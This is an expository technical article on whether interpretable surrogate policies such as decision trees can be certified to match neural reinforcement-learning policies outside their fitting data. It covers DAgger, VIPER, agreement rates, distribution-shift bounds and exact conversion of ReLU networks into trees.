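# Certifying that an interpretable surrogate mirrors a neural policy outside the states it was fitted on

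## What a surrogate policy is and what it would mean to certify one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot, a market), receives rewards, and gradually changes to earn more of them. In most current systems, a neural network chooses the actions, and a person can tell almost nothing about why it chose one action over another by reading its many numerical weights. A common remedy is to fit a simpler model, usually called a surrogate, to the network's choices and read that instead. The surrogate is usually a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action) or a linear formula.

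A surrogate is useful as an explanation only if it does what the network does. Researchers normally check this on the kinds of situation they used to fit the surrogate, but people also want explanations for other situations, such as a broken sensor, unusual weather, or an opponent who behaves oddly. Certifying a surrogate would mean giving evidence, with stated limits, that it still matches the network in those situations.

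### The shortcut in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the opponent misses. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play Pong and turned one of them into a decision tree. The tree chose its moves from the vertical distance between the two paddles and seemed largely to ignore the ball. This is a workable way to play because the game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers ran a random player for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a Pearson correlation of 99.6%.

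One rule might move the player's paddle toward the height of the ball, and another might move it toward the height of the opponent. The rules can give different moves only when the player's paddle is between those two heights, which are close together in ordinary play. Both rules therefore fit recorded matches almost equally well, and the recordings alone provide very little evidence of which one a network has learned.

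The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Before this change, the object-based agents averaged 17.2 points and the pixel-based agents 16.4, on a scale from −21 to 21. Afterward, both dropped to the level of random play.

Delfosse and colleagues trained two separate kinds of agent. One was a convolutional network that saw stacks of four black-and-white frames. The other was a much smaller network, with two layers of 64 units, that received a list of the objects on the screen with their positions and the distances between them. They distilled the tree only from the object-based network, so it can suggest what the pixel-based network was doing only by analogy.

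The joint collapse also doesn't show that the two agents behave alike. A player who misses every ball loses 21 to 0 whether the paddle sits in a corner, jitters in the middle or drifts the wrong way. Testing whether two policies choose the same actions requires giving both the same situations and comparing their actions in each one. The missing paddle also produces images that the pixel-based network was not trained on, and the network may fail on them for reasons unrelated to following the opponent.

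A later experiment, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), avoids part of that last difficulty. It kept the opponent in view but froze it whenever the ball was travelling toward the agent, which doesn't make the game harder for a human. Networks trained with DQN, a method that learns to estimate the value of each action, fell from 19 points to −15. Those trained with PPO, which adjusts the policy directly, fell from 18 to −15. But networks trained with IMPALA, a distributed method that used a more complex architecture, fell only from 9 to 6. So Pong doesn't force a network to rely on the opponent's paddle, and a tree built around that paddle could describe some of these networks well and others poorly.

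### States, policies and agreement

A *state* is the description of the environment that a policy receives at one moment. One of the Pong agents receives four frames, and the other receives a list of coordinates. A *policy* maps each state to an action. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, such as a match, and the *return* is the total reward a policy earns in it. The *target network*, $\pi^*$, is the neural policy to be explained. The *surrogate*, $\hat\pi$, is the readable policy that imitates it, and *distillation* is the process of fitting the surrogate to the target network.

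The standard measure of success is the *agreement rate*, the share of states in which both policies choose the same action. Qian and Zhao (2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, compute it as

$$F(\hat\pi,\pi^*) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the actions match and 0 if they differ. In their paper $S$ also stands for the set of all possible states, which makes the formula look like a claim about the whole environment. The scores they report are averages over 100 episodes of play. A more careful notation names the distribution $D$ that the states come from:

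$$A_D(\hat\pi,\pi^*) = \Pr_{s \sim D}\left[\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)\right].$$

Two policies can agree at very different rates depending on the distribution of states over which agreement is measured. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a network for the maze game Ms. Pac-Man took the same action throughout its recorded play. Every surrogate matched it trivially, and the paper sets the result aside as uninformative. A perfect score on those states does not show what the network would do in states where it might choose a different action.

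The *sampling distribution* is the distribution of states used to fit and check the surrogate. A state is *off-distribution* if it is rare or absent there, such as a state with a frozen opponent in ordinary Pong. The *region of use* is the set of states in which someone intends to rely on the surrogate's explanation. If the region of use lies well inside the sampling distribution, an ordinary test on fresh episodes provides much of the evidence needed to trust the explanation. That test may not be enough if a reader of the tree wants to know how the network would handle an opponent that stands still.

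When actions are continuous, such as a force or a steering angle, the surrogate and the policy almost never match exactly, so researchers measure the size of the difference instead. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rule-based surrogates to such policies, uses the mean squared error between the two outputs on test data. This error depends on $D$ in the same way.

### How distillation works

The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which records each state the target network visits over a number of episodes, together with the action it takes there, and then fits a tree or a formula to those pairs by ordinary supervised learning. Qian and colleagues did this with 1,000 episodes per environment in their ReShap experiments.

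The weakness of the recipe appears once the surrogate takes control. Suppose the network drives a simulated car and keeps to the middle of the road. All the recorded states then show a car in the middle of the road. The surrogate makes one small steering error and finds itself near the kerb, where it has no examples to draw on, so it errs again and drifts further out. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe this compounding of errors, which in the worst case makes the expected number of mistakes grow with the square of the episode's length. Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

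1. Run the target network, record its states and actions, and fit a first surrogate.
2. Let the surrogate control the next batch of episodes and record the states it visits.
3. Look up what the target network would have done in each of those states, and add the pairs to the data.
4. Fit a new surrogate to everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best on validation.

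Ross and colleagues also let the expert keep control for a fraction of the time in step 2. This helps in early rounds, when a bad surrogate may reach states that no later one will visit. In one of their experiments, a racing game, the expert was a person. When the expert is a neural network, step 3 takes almost no effort because the network can be queried as often as needed. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, consider the need for access to the network the main drawback of such methods and propose an alternative that works from a fixed set of recorded trajectories.

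DAgger treats all disagreements alike. VIPER, the method behind the Pong tree, does not. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, start from the observation that a wrong action matters a great deal in some states and hardly at all in others. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target network afterwards, and let $V(s)$ be the return from following the network straight away. VIPER gives each state the weight

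$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

which is the loss from taking the worst possible action there. The rest of the loop resembles DAgger's, with one extra step. Before fitting each tree, the algorithm draws a new training set from the collected data, picking states with probability proportional to $w(s)$. When a pole is about to topple off a cart, one wrong push forfeits all later reward, so that state turns up often. A state in which every action leads to much the same result almost disappears. The gain is compactness: Bastani and colleagues obtained trees of under 1,000 nodes that played Pong perfectly from a symbolic description of the screen, and trees of that size are also easier to prove things about.

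Some training methods produce no $Q$. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point out that one of them is PPO, which was used to train the Pong agents of 2024. For such networks, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to each action. The weight then reflects how low a probability the network gives an action, which may not match how much reward depends on the choice.

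VIPER's weighting is sensible for someone who wants a good controller, but it has a drawback for someone who wants an explanation. A small tree has a limited number of splits, and VIPER uses them where mistakes have serious consequences. If a reader wonders why the network makes a certain move when little is at stake, the answer comes from the part of the tree fitted to the least data.

Both methods sample a wider range of states than behaviour cloning does, but only within what the training environment allows. DAgger adds states that the surrogate's own mistakes lead to, such as the car near the kerb, but it cannot add a state that no sequence of actions produces. In Pong, the opponent follows the ball whoever controls the other paddle. The heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6% even in matches with a random player, who presumably reached many positions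 that a trained agent never would. More rounds of DAgger or VIPER in the ordinary game would therefore keep producing data in which the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly interchangeable. Separating them requires changing the game itself or constructing states by hand.

### Equal return, equal actions, equal reasons

Work on surrogates often combines three different claims: that the surrogate gets the same reward as the network, that it chooses the same actions, and that it chooses them for the same reasons. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

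A surrogate can earn a high return while often disagreeing with the original policy's actions, or agree with most of them and still earn a low return. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Qian and colleagues distilled a DQN into a tree and into a logistic regression, a formula that turns weighted sums of the inputs into action probabilities.

| Surrogate of the LunarLander DQN network | Agreement with the network | Share of the network's return |
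|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The tree matches the network more often than the regression does but lands far worse. The regression earns almost twice what the network does, which is a reason to doubt that it mirrors the network. It had room to do better because the DQN network was one of the weaker agents in that environment. Qian and Zhao had seen the same pattern a year earlier in two Atari games, where a surrogate with 82.9% agreement played badly and one with 54.7% outperformed its network. Bastani and colleagues constructed an artificial problem in which one policy departs from the expert on a share of its states that shrinks toward zero as episodes get longer, yet earns nothing, while another departs on a fixed share and earns nearly the maximum.

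*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a milder example. A tree distilled from a network kept a pole balanced on a cart for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. The network could apply any force within its range, but the tree had only a few fixed force levels, and under its control the pole swung back and forth between two angles. The tree's forces tracked the network's closely, but even with perfect success at the task, it only approximated the network's actions and did not capture its fine corrections.

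Whether return or agreement should come first depends on the surrogate's purpose. Qian and colleagues treat return as the primary measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic, which is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the network. Kohler and colleagues distilled roughly 40,000 small policies from existing networks and compared them by return and by how easy they would be to read, which suits their question of whether readable policies have to perform worse. Neither choice helps much if the network will stay in use and the surrogate is meant to explain it. In that case agreement comes first, and outperforming the network is a fault in the surrogate. *ORCAID* at least separates the two measures, reporting the reward ratio under performance and the error under fidelity.

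Two policies can choose the same actions for different reasons. The two Pong rules are the plainest case, and Blüml and colleagues describe agents of this kind as selecting "the right actions for the wrong reasons". Heat maps of the screen did not reveal the problem. In the 2024 study, the maps looked reassuring because they marked both paddles and the ball as important to the pixel-based agents, but they did not show how the agents used them.

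Much of the claim that a surrogate and a network act for the same reasons is a claim that they agree on more states. If they still make the same moves when the ball and the opponent's paddle vary independently, then both depend on those two features in the same way, as far as anyone can tell from their behaviour. The rest of the claim is about the computation inside. Two networks can produce the same output for every input through different steps, and comparing their actions can't reveal that difference.

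A trading example from Dispoto and colleagues shows how the claims get conflated in practice. Their expert, built from boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, bought or sold a financial instrument based on many features of the order book. They fitted a linear surrogate whose weights amounted to a rule to buy when the best bid was larger in volume than the best offer and sell when it was smaller. The surrogate's profit was satisfactory compared with the expert's, and they concluded that "the agent learned a simple imbalance rule". Yet the importance scores of the expert's own components were high for most of the features. They credit the surrogate with revealing a pattern that the importance scores had missed, and they may be right, since their fitting procedure penalises differences from the expert's action probabilities. But a surrogate could also have earned a similar profit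 by following a simpler rule than the expert's. An agreement rate for that task, especially on the days when the bid-offer rule and the other features point in opposite directions, would have helped to show whether the expert had learned that rule.

### What a certificate has to contain

Statisticians have worked on a closely related problem since the 1980s. Engineers and climate scientists use *simulators*, computer models of physical systems that may take hours or weeks for a single run. Because they cannot run a simulator for every setting they care about, they fit an *emulator*, a fast statistical approximation with a stated uncertainty at each setting, and they have developed diagnostics for deciding when to trust it. Here the target network corresponds to the simulator and the surrogate to the emulator. Unlike an emulator, a decision tree normally comes with no estimate of its own uncertainty,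 and its output jumps from one action to another, while an emulator's usually varies smoothly. The network, unlike a slow simulator, runs in a fraction of a second. It also produces an output for any input that someone can construct, including screens that the game would never show, which makes off-distribution certification conceivable.

A *certificate*, as the word is used from here on, is a claim of fidelity with four parts. It names the region or distribution of states that it covers. It gives a tolerance, meaning how much disagreement it permits. It gives a confidence, meaning how sure one may be that the claim holds. And it lists the assumptions on which the rest depends. In its statistical form it reads: with confidence $1-\delta$,

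$$\Pr_{s \sim D}\left[\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)\right] \le \varepsilon .$$

Strict certification requires a proof, instead of a confidence level, that the surrogate and the neural policy agree at every state in a region $R$, so $\hat\pi(s)=\pi^*(s)$ for all $s \in R$.

The two forms differ greatly in practice. Suppose a certificate for Pong allows 1% disagreement over ordinary matches, and the ball and the opponent's paddle are clearly apart in only 0.5% of the states in those matches. The surrogate could disagree with the neural policy in all of those states and the certificate would still be true. A strict certificate over all arrangements of ball and paddles would rule this out but would be much harder to obtain.

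The assumptions are the easiest part of a certificate to leave out. One is about how the states are sampled. Consecutive frames of a match are nearly identical, so a thousand frames from one match carry far less information than a thousand states drawn independently, and a confidence level that ignores this will be too high. Another is about what each policy takes as input. The Pong tree takes object positions, which Delfosse and colleagues read from the game's memory, while a pixel-based network takes images. Comparing the two requires a rule for turning each image into a list of objects, and the certificate is only as reliable as that rule. Qian and colleagues' Atari surrogates work from 16 numbers that a convolutional network extracts from the screen, so they do not explain how the network gets those numbers.

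The 78.0% for LunarLander is an ordinary published figure, and it falls well short of this standard. It has a tolerance of sorts, 22% disagreement. Its natural distribution is the set of states that the network visits, because Qian and colleagues fitted the tree to those states. A certificate would also need a confidence level that allows for the dependence between successive states of a landing, and a statement of whether anyone means to rely on the tree for landings that the network never flew.

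## What theory allows one to infer from agreement on sampled states

An agreement rate is an average over single states from one distribution. People who rely on a surrogate usually want to know more, such as whether a whole episode would end the same way under either policy, or whether the two would still match after conditions change. Elementary probability gives a bound for each case, but both bounds are very weak at the agreement rates researchers usually report.

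### From single steps to whole episodes

Suppose the network and the surrogate each play an episode from the same starting state, and the same random events affect both. They pass through the same states up to and including the first one in which they choose different actions, and their episodes can differ only after that.

Let $e_t$ be the probability that the network, at step $t$, is in a state where the surrogate would act differently. If the first disagreement comes at step $t$, the two policies have shared a path until then, so the network is in such a state at that step. The probability of any disagreement in an episode of $H$ steps is therefore at most $e_1 + \dots + e_H = He$, where $e$ is the average disagreement rate per step. It follows that for any event in an episode, such as a crash,

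$$\left|\Pr_{\hat\pi}[\text{crash}] - \Pr_{\pi^*}[\text{crash}]\right| \le He .$$

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) report 97.9% agreement for trees distilled from drone controllers, with episodes of 200 steps. Here $e = 0.021$ and $H = 200$, so the bound $He$ is 4.2. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so this bound rules out nothing. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 would require $e$ to be at most 0.00005, or one disagreement in 20,000 states.

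The bound is loose mainly because it treats every disagreement as potentially fatal. Disagreements are probably common. If they occurred independently at each step, about 98.6% of 200-step episodes would contain at least one. Most may be harmless, but an agreement rate doesn't show which. The worst case is also possible. A surrogate that makes one wrong move in every tenth episode, and crashes each time, has a disagreement rate of only 0.0005, but its crash probability is off by exactly $He = 0.1$.

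The same argument shows why errors in behaviour cloning can grow quadratically with episode length. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let $J$ be the total cost of an episode of $T$ steps, and let $\epsilon$ be the disagreement rate on the expert's states. The surrogate $\hat\pi$ leaves the path of the expert $\pi^*$ with probability at most $T\epsilon$ and adds at most $T$ to the cost after that, so $J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost does grow quadratically.

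### From one distribution to another

The horizon bound assumes that episodes begin, and the environment responds, as they did in the test. Now suppose that the states come from a new distribution $D'$ instead of the sampling distribution $D$. Both policies are fixed, so the set of states on which they disagree stays the same. Only the frequency with which those states occur can change. If no state becomes more than $w$ times as likely as before, then

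$$\Pr_{s \sim D'}[\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)] \le w \cdot \Pr_{s \sim D}[\hat\pi(s) \neq \pi^*(s)], \qquad w = \max_s \frac{D'(s)}{D(s)} .$$

The number $w$ is the largest density ratio, and it is infinite if $D'$ includes states to which $D$ gives no probability. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) handles such states with a separate term for the share of the new distribution that lies outside the old one. For a surrogate, all of that share has to count as possible disagreement, because the old sample contains no evidence about it. Pong with a frozen opponent is one such case.

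*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) presents a second bound, by Ben-David and colleagues, which adds to the old error instead of multiplying it. The error under the new distribution is at most the old error plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, plus terms for a change in the correct answers and for learning from a finite sample. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of states. For a fixed surrogate and a fixed network, the other terms drop out, so the new disagreement rate is at most the old rate plus this distance.

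Suppose that a drone is close to a wall in 1% of the sampled states, and that the surrogate disagrees with the policy in 2.1% of all sampled states. The surrogate could be wrong in every near-wall state, which would account for 1 percentage point of the disagreement and leave 1.1 points for the other states. If the drone spends 30% of its time near walls in deployment, and nothing else changes, near-wall states could contribute 30 percentage points of disagreement and the rest about 0.8. A surrogate with 2.1% disagreement in testing could therefore disagree with the policy about 30.8% of the time in use.

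In this example the density ratio is 30, so the first bound gives 63%. The total variation distance is 0.29, so the second gives 31.1%, which is almost exact. But the second bound barely improves as the surrogate gets better. If the original disagreement rate were 0.01%, the second bound would still be 29%, while the first would fall to 0.3%.

Density ratios can also become very large when a state has many variables. If ten independent features each have a value that becomes twice as likely, the combination of those values becomes 1,024 times as likely. Even with one variable, the ratio can be unbounded. If the standard deviation of a normally distributed sensor error doubles, the ratio has no upper limit, because extreme errors that almost never occurred before become far more frequent. If it halves, the ratio is at most 2. The ratio bound is therefore most useful when the new conditions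 concentrate on states that were already common, and of little use when they spread beyond those states.

A tester who suspects that walls matter can sample more states near walls and report agreement there separately, but this does not cover regions that nobody thought to list. Drawing more states from the original distribution does not help either. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, 2020) bounds how well local surrogates do on unseen data, but only for data from the same distribution as the sample.

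### What the imitation theorems bound

The main theorems for DAgger and VIPER concern return rather than agreement, so they do not improve on the two bounds above.

DAgger comes closer to a guarantee of agreement. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$ and with unlimited data in each, one of its surrogates has an imitation loss of at most $\epsilon_N + O(1/T)$ on the states it visits itself. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best available policy on the states from all the rounds. If the loss is never smaller than the disagreement rate, this bound also limits disagreement, but only along the surrogate's own paths, and the limit is high if no readable policy fits the network well. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which a decision tree doesn't provide.

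From there, Ross and colleagues move on to the cost of an episode, as Bastani and colleagues do for VIPER. The VIPER bound is

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\epsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1),$$

where $J$ is now the negative of the return, and $\epsilon_N$ counts each mistake with VIPER's weight for that state. The inequality runs in one direction only, so a surrogate that outperforms the network satisfies it however often the two disagree. Bastani and colleagues prove it for an idealised algorithm with a convex loss. They acknowledge that trees don't have such a loss and that VIPER relies on a heuristic in its place, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trees that people read.

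Bastani and colleagues built an artificial problem in which a policy's agreement with the expert and its return can differ. The states form a line, numbered here from −99 to 99, and the agent starts at 0 and has up to 300 steps. Reaching the right end gives a reward slightly below 300, say 299.5. Reaching the left end gives no reward, but stepping down from −98, just before that end, leads to a state with the full reward of 300. The expert walks left to −98 and steps down.

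A policy that always goes left makes 100 choices before its episode ends. It differs from the expert in one of them, at −98, but the reward depends on that step, so the policy earns nothing. A policy that always goes right also makes 100 choices and earns 299.5, though it differs from the expert in 99 of them. VIPER's criterion ranks the second policy higher, even though the first describes the expert's route almost perfectly. Anyone who read the second policy as an explanation would conclude that the expert heads right, when it actually heads left.

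The same work gives a less artificial example, a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. A network and a tree of 31 nodes both achieved the maximum score in test runs, but a solver then found starting positions near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The network did not have this fault.

Later theorems have the same limitation. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, treat the building of a tree as a clustering problem: states that reach the same leaf should have similar action values $Q(s,a)$. They bound the loss of return for a tree with $L$ leaves by

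$$O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\;Q_{\max}\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the average cosine distance between the action values of states in the same leaf and $Q_{\max}$ measures the largest action values. The result is unusual in taking the size of the tree into account, although the derivation assumes a perfectly balanced tree. With $\epsilon$ held fixed, going from 15 leaves to 1,023 lowers the bound by a factor of only 1.7. And if two actions are worth almost the same in some state, the tree can choose the other one at almost no cost in return, so a small return gap is compatible with many disagreements.

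The bound that Dispoto and colleagues use takes a measure of agreement as an input. It limits the loss of return by two terms, one of which is proportional to the square of the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities over all states. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99 (each later reward counts 1% less than the one before), that square is multiplied by 495,000. To keep this term below 1, when the maximum return is 100, the action probabilities would have to match to within about 0.0014 in every state. Knowing that they match this closely would already certify the surrogate, but the training procedure estimates the difference only on states that the expert visits.

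We could infer agreement from return if we also assumed that in every state the network's action is better than each alternative by at least $\Delta$, measured in return when the network takes over again afterwards. Each disagreement would then lower the return by at least $\Delta$, so a surrogate whose return over $T$ steps is $G$ below the network's could disagree with it on at most a fraction $G/(T\Delta)$ of the states it visits. In the line example, $\Delta$ is zero at most positions, because an agent that steps right can still turn back in time. Real tasks have many such states, and an imperfect network will sometimes choose an action that is worse than the alternative.

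### Whether a simpler model must differ somewhere

These bounds do not rule out a surrogate that matches its network perfectly, but Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong". She reasons that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary, and that the original would itself have been interpretable.

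With that addition, Rudin's argument implies that either the surrogate is wrong somewhere, or the network computes something simple and the surrogate can replace it. The second possibility is plausible. A network with a million weights might do no more than move a paddle toward a ball, and a small tree could then match it everywhere, even though the network's weights would be unreadable. The argument does not establish which possibility holds for a given network.

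Rudin also argues that if a surrogate agrees with a model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so none can be trusted. This holds as long as nobody knows which tenth is wrong. If a proof or a well-designed test showed that all the disagreements fall in one region, explanations outside it would remain usable.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves a complexity gap theorem: if an explanation $g$ of $f$ has $K(g) < K(f) - c$, for some constant $c$, then $g$ and $f$ differ on at least one input. Otherwise, $g$ would equal $f$ on every input, so the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, and $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

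The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition and its conclusion is weak. It guarantees only that the two functions differ on at least one input, without showing where that input is, how many others there are, or whether it can ever occur. Its premise is also hard to check, because no algorithm can compute $K(f)$ in general and the number of weights gives only an upper limit. The limit may be much lower for a network trained in a simulator, because the simulator, training code and random seed together regenerate the network, so its complexity cannot be much more than their combined length. Its complexity may still exceed that of a small tree, but by far less than the number of weights suggests.

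Rao then claims that a simpler explanation must have a nonzero average error under any distribution of inputs. This doesn't follow when the distribution leaves some inputs out. A network might follow a simple rule in every state that occurs and behave erratically on inputs that never occur. The rule would then be much less complex than the network but have zero average error.

A theorem in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) starts from a more useful premise, the distance between the network and a class of readable models, such as all trees of a given size. This distance is the worst-case error of the best model in the class. No matter how accurate an explanation from that class is around one input, its error is at least that distance in some other neighbourhood. The proof finds the input where the explanation does worst and draws a line to it from the original input. With discrete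 actions the distance is either 0 or 1, so either some tree of that size matches the network everywhere or every such tree is wrong on at least one input. As with Rao's theorem, that input may be one that no environment produces.

This suggests a reply to the claim that surrogates must be wrong, namely that the differences may all lie outside the region of use. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) treats coverage, the region a surrogate is meant to describe, as a trade-off with the surrogate's complexity and fidelity. Another of Rao's results supports this reply. For smooth functions, the complexity needed for a given average accuracy depends on the dimension of the set where the data lie, which can be much lower than the number of inputs. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 coordinates lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the exponent in the bound is 10 instead of 1,000. The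 reply works only if someone can specify the region of use and show that the differences fall outside it.

The other reply is to deploy the surrogate itself. If a readable policy performs well enough, it doesn't need to mirror the network. Rudin recommends something similar, noting that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. Bastani and colleagues found that a three-node tree could balance a pole on a cart perfectly. In the harder task of making a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" run, their tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes, too many for a person to read. Replacing a network also doesn't help someone investigating what it has already done.

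### Assumptions that would extend an agreement result

Research on *domain adaptation*, which studies learners that train on one distribution and face another, has examined what an inference to new conditions requires. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider three assumptions:

- The two distributions of inputs are similar.
- Some model in the chosen class has a low error on both.
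- The correct answer for a given input is the same under both, a condition known as covariate shift.

They prove that if either of the first two assumptions is missing, the remaining ones do not guarantee successful learning, whatever the algorithm. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that the error can then exceed one half with high probability, which is worse than tossing a coin between two actions.

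The third assumption holds automatically for a surrogate if the network has no memory, because the network then gives the same output for a state wherever that state came from. But Ben David and colleagues single out this assumption as "rather weak". For example, a network might push a cart left when its position is an even number of millimetres and right when it is odd. If the sample contains only even positions, a one-leaf tree that always pushes left agrees with the network on the whole sample. It is wrong on every odd position, even though the two sets of positions are so finely interleaved that no small tree could tell them apart.

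A common remedy is to give more weight to old samples that resemble the new conditions. Ben-David and colleagues show that reweighting can greatly improve the result in one problem and badly damage it in another, even when the two look identical in the available data. Someone who refits a tree with extra weight on near-wall states therefore can't tell from the old sample alone whether this helped.

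Assuming smoothness would exclude the odd-and-even network. Suppose a network outputs a force that changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the state. A query at one state then bounds the output at nearby states. Rao's construction for such functions divides the state space into small cells, and one query at the centre of each cell determines the output throughout that cell to within $\delta$. With states scaled to the range from 0 to 1, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, four state variables require 10,000 cells. Sixteen variables, the number used by Qian and colleagues' Atari surrogates, require about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$.

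Neural networks with bounded weights and suitable activation functions satisfy such a condition, but $L$ may be large. At $L = 10$, the four-variable case needs 100 million cells. When actions are discrete, the chosen action changes abruptly at the boundary between two choices, so smoothness helps only at states where the network scores one action clearly above the others.

The cluster assumption, a weaker kind of smoothness, requires only that boundaries between different answers run through regions where data are rare, as *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) explains. This is plausible for photographs of cats and dogs, but much less so for a controller that balances a pole by pushing left or right. The pole is nearly upright most of the time, and that is where the controller switches between pushing left and pushing right.

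The strongest of these assumptions is that the network and the surrogate share a structure. If the network had the same form as the surrogate and differed only in a few unknown numbers, fitting those numbers on one distribution would give the right answer on others. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) presents a theorem of this kind, in which the error under the new distribution depends on how well the old data determine the parameters that matter there. For a linear rule with two inputs whose correlation is 0.996, as for the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, the formula implies that one would need about 125 times as much data to predict equally well once the inputs vary independently. That amount of data is manageable, but the result applies only if the rule really is linear. A tree of limited size normally simplifies the network, in which case the best-fitting tree depends on which states are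 in the sample.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) shows that, even under strong assumptions of this kind, the number of samples needed for learning can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. This can happen even when a model from a small class fits the new task perfectly.

Bounded shift is the only assumption that depends on the deployment rather than the network. An operator who knows how often each kind of state will occur can calculate the density ratio, which methods such as conformal prediction under shift also need. The ratio is usually unknown for a broken sensor or a new kind of opponent.

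The impossibility theorems assume that the learner has no correct answers for the new distribution, which need not hold for surrogates. In medical diagnosis, for instance, getting those answers may take a great deal of expert time. For a surrogate, the correct answer is whatever the network does, so one query supplies it. The theorems therefore rule out extrapolation from old samples, but not a fresh comparison on new states. The tester still has to produce those states, and a comparison on states made by hand establishes agreement on those states only. To turn that result into an agreement rate for the deployment, the tester must know how often such states will occur.

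## Proofs that a surrogate and a network choose the same action

A proof that two policies agree throughout a region is the strongest evidence that they agree on states there that the fitting data never reached. It covers every state in the region, however rare. The proof doesn't depend on how states are sampled, so it still holds when conditions change, as long as the new states lie inside the region. Errors also don't build up over an episode that stays inside the region.

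Such a proof requires a mathematical description of the region it covers. A range for each sensor reading is easy to write down, but the set of screens that Pong would show with a motionless opponent is not. The proof also has to cover states inside the region that never occur in practice, and it fails if the surrogate and the network disagree in even one of them.

### Converting the network into an equivalent tree

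Many control networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0,z)$, which is either zero or the sum unchanged. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to a set of linear formulas. A tree whose tests are linear inequalities can therefore reproduce the network exactly.

A toy Pong controller receives the ball's height $b$ and its paddle's height $p$. It has two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,b-p)$ and $h_2=\max(0,p-b)$. Moving up scores $h_1$, moving down scores $h_2$, and staying put always scores 1. The controller picks the action with the highest score and stays put if there is a tie. If the ball is higher than the paddle, only $h_1$ is positive, and the controller moves up when $b-p>1$. Otherwise, it moves down when $p-b>1$. The equivalent tree first tests whether $b-p>0$, then makes one of these two comparisons, and has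 four leaves.

This tree is easy to read, but its tests involve two variables at once. Most distillation methods produce trees that compare one variable at a time with a fixed number. Unless $b-p$ is a feature, such a tree can only approximate the diagonal line $b-p=1$ with a staircase, so it will be wrong in some states on either side of the line.

Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, automated the conversion for networks with discrete actions. Their algorithm starts with a single node and applies these rules from the top down:

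1. If some of the states that reach the node switch a hidden unit on and others leave it off, split on that unit's weighted sum.
2. If every hidden unit is settled but more than one action can still have the highest score, split on the difference between two scores.
3. Otherwise a single action wins, and the node becomes a leaf.

Each check determines whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which standard software can do quickly. The tree omits any split with no possible inputs on one side. Chang and colleagues prove that the finished tree chooses the same action as the network for every possible input. They call the tree soft because each node passes its weighted sum through an S-shaped function, but the node then compares the output with 0.5, so it is an ordinary yes-or-no test.

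The paper's smallest example has one hidden unit and gives a tree with three leaves. Two of the leaves choose the same action, and one of them covers only the strip where an input lies between 0 and 0.001. A single test would have been enough to choose the same actions as the tree. The algorithm follows the network's arithmetic, so it keeps splits that don't affect the action.

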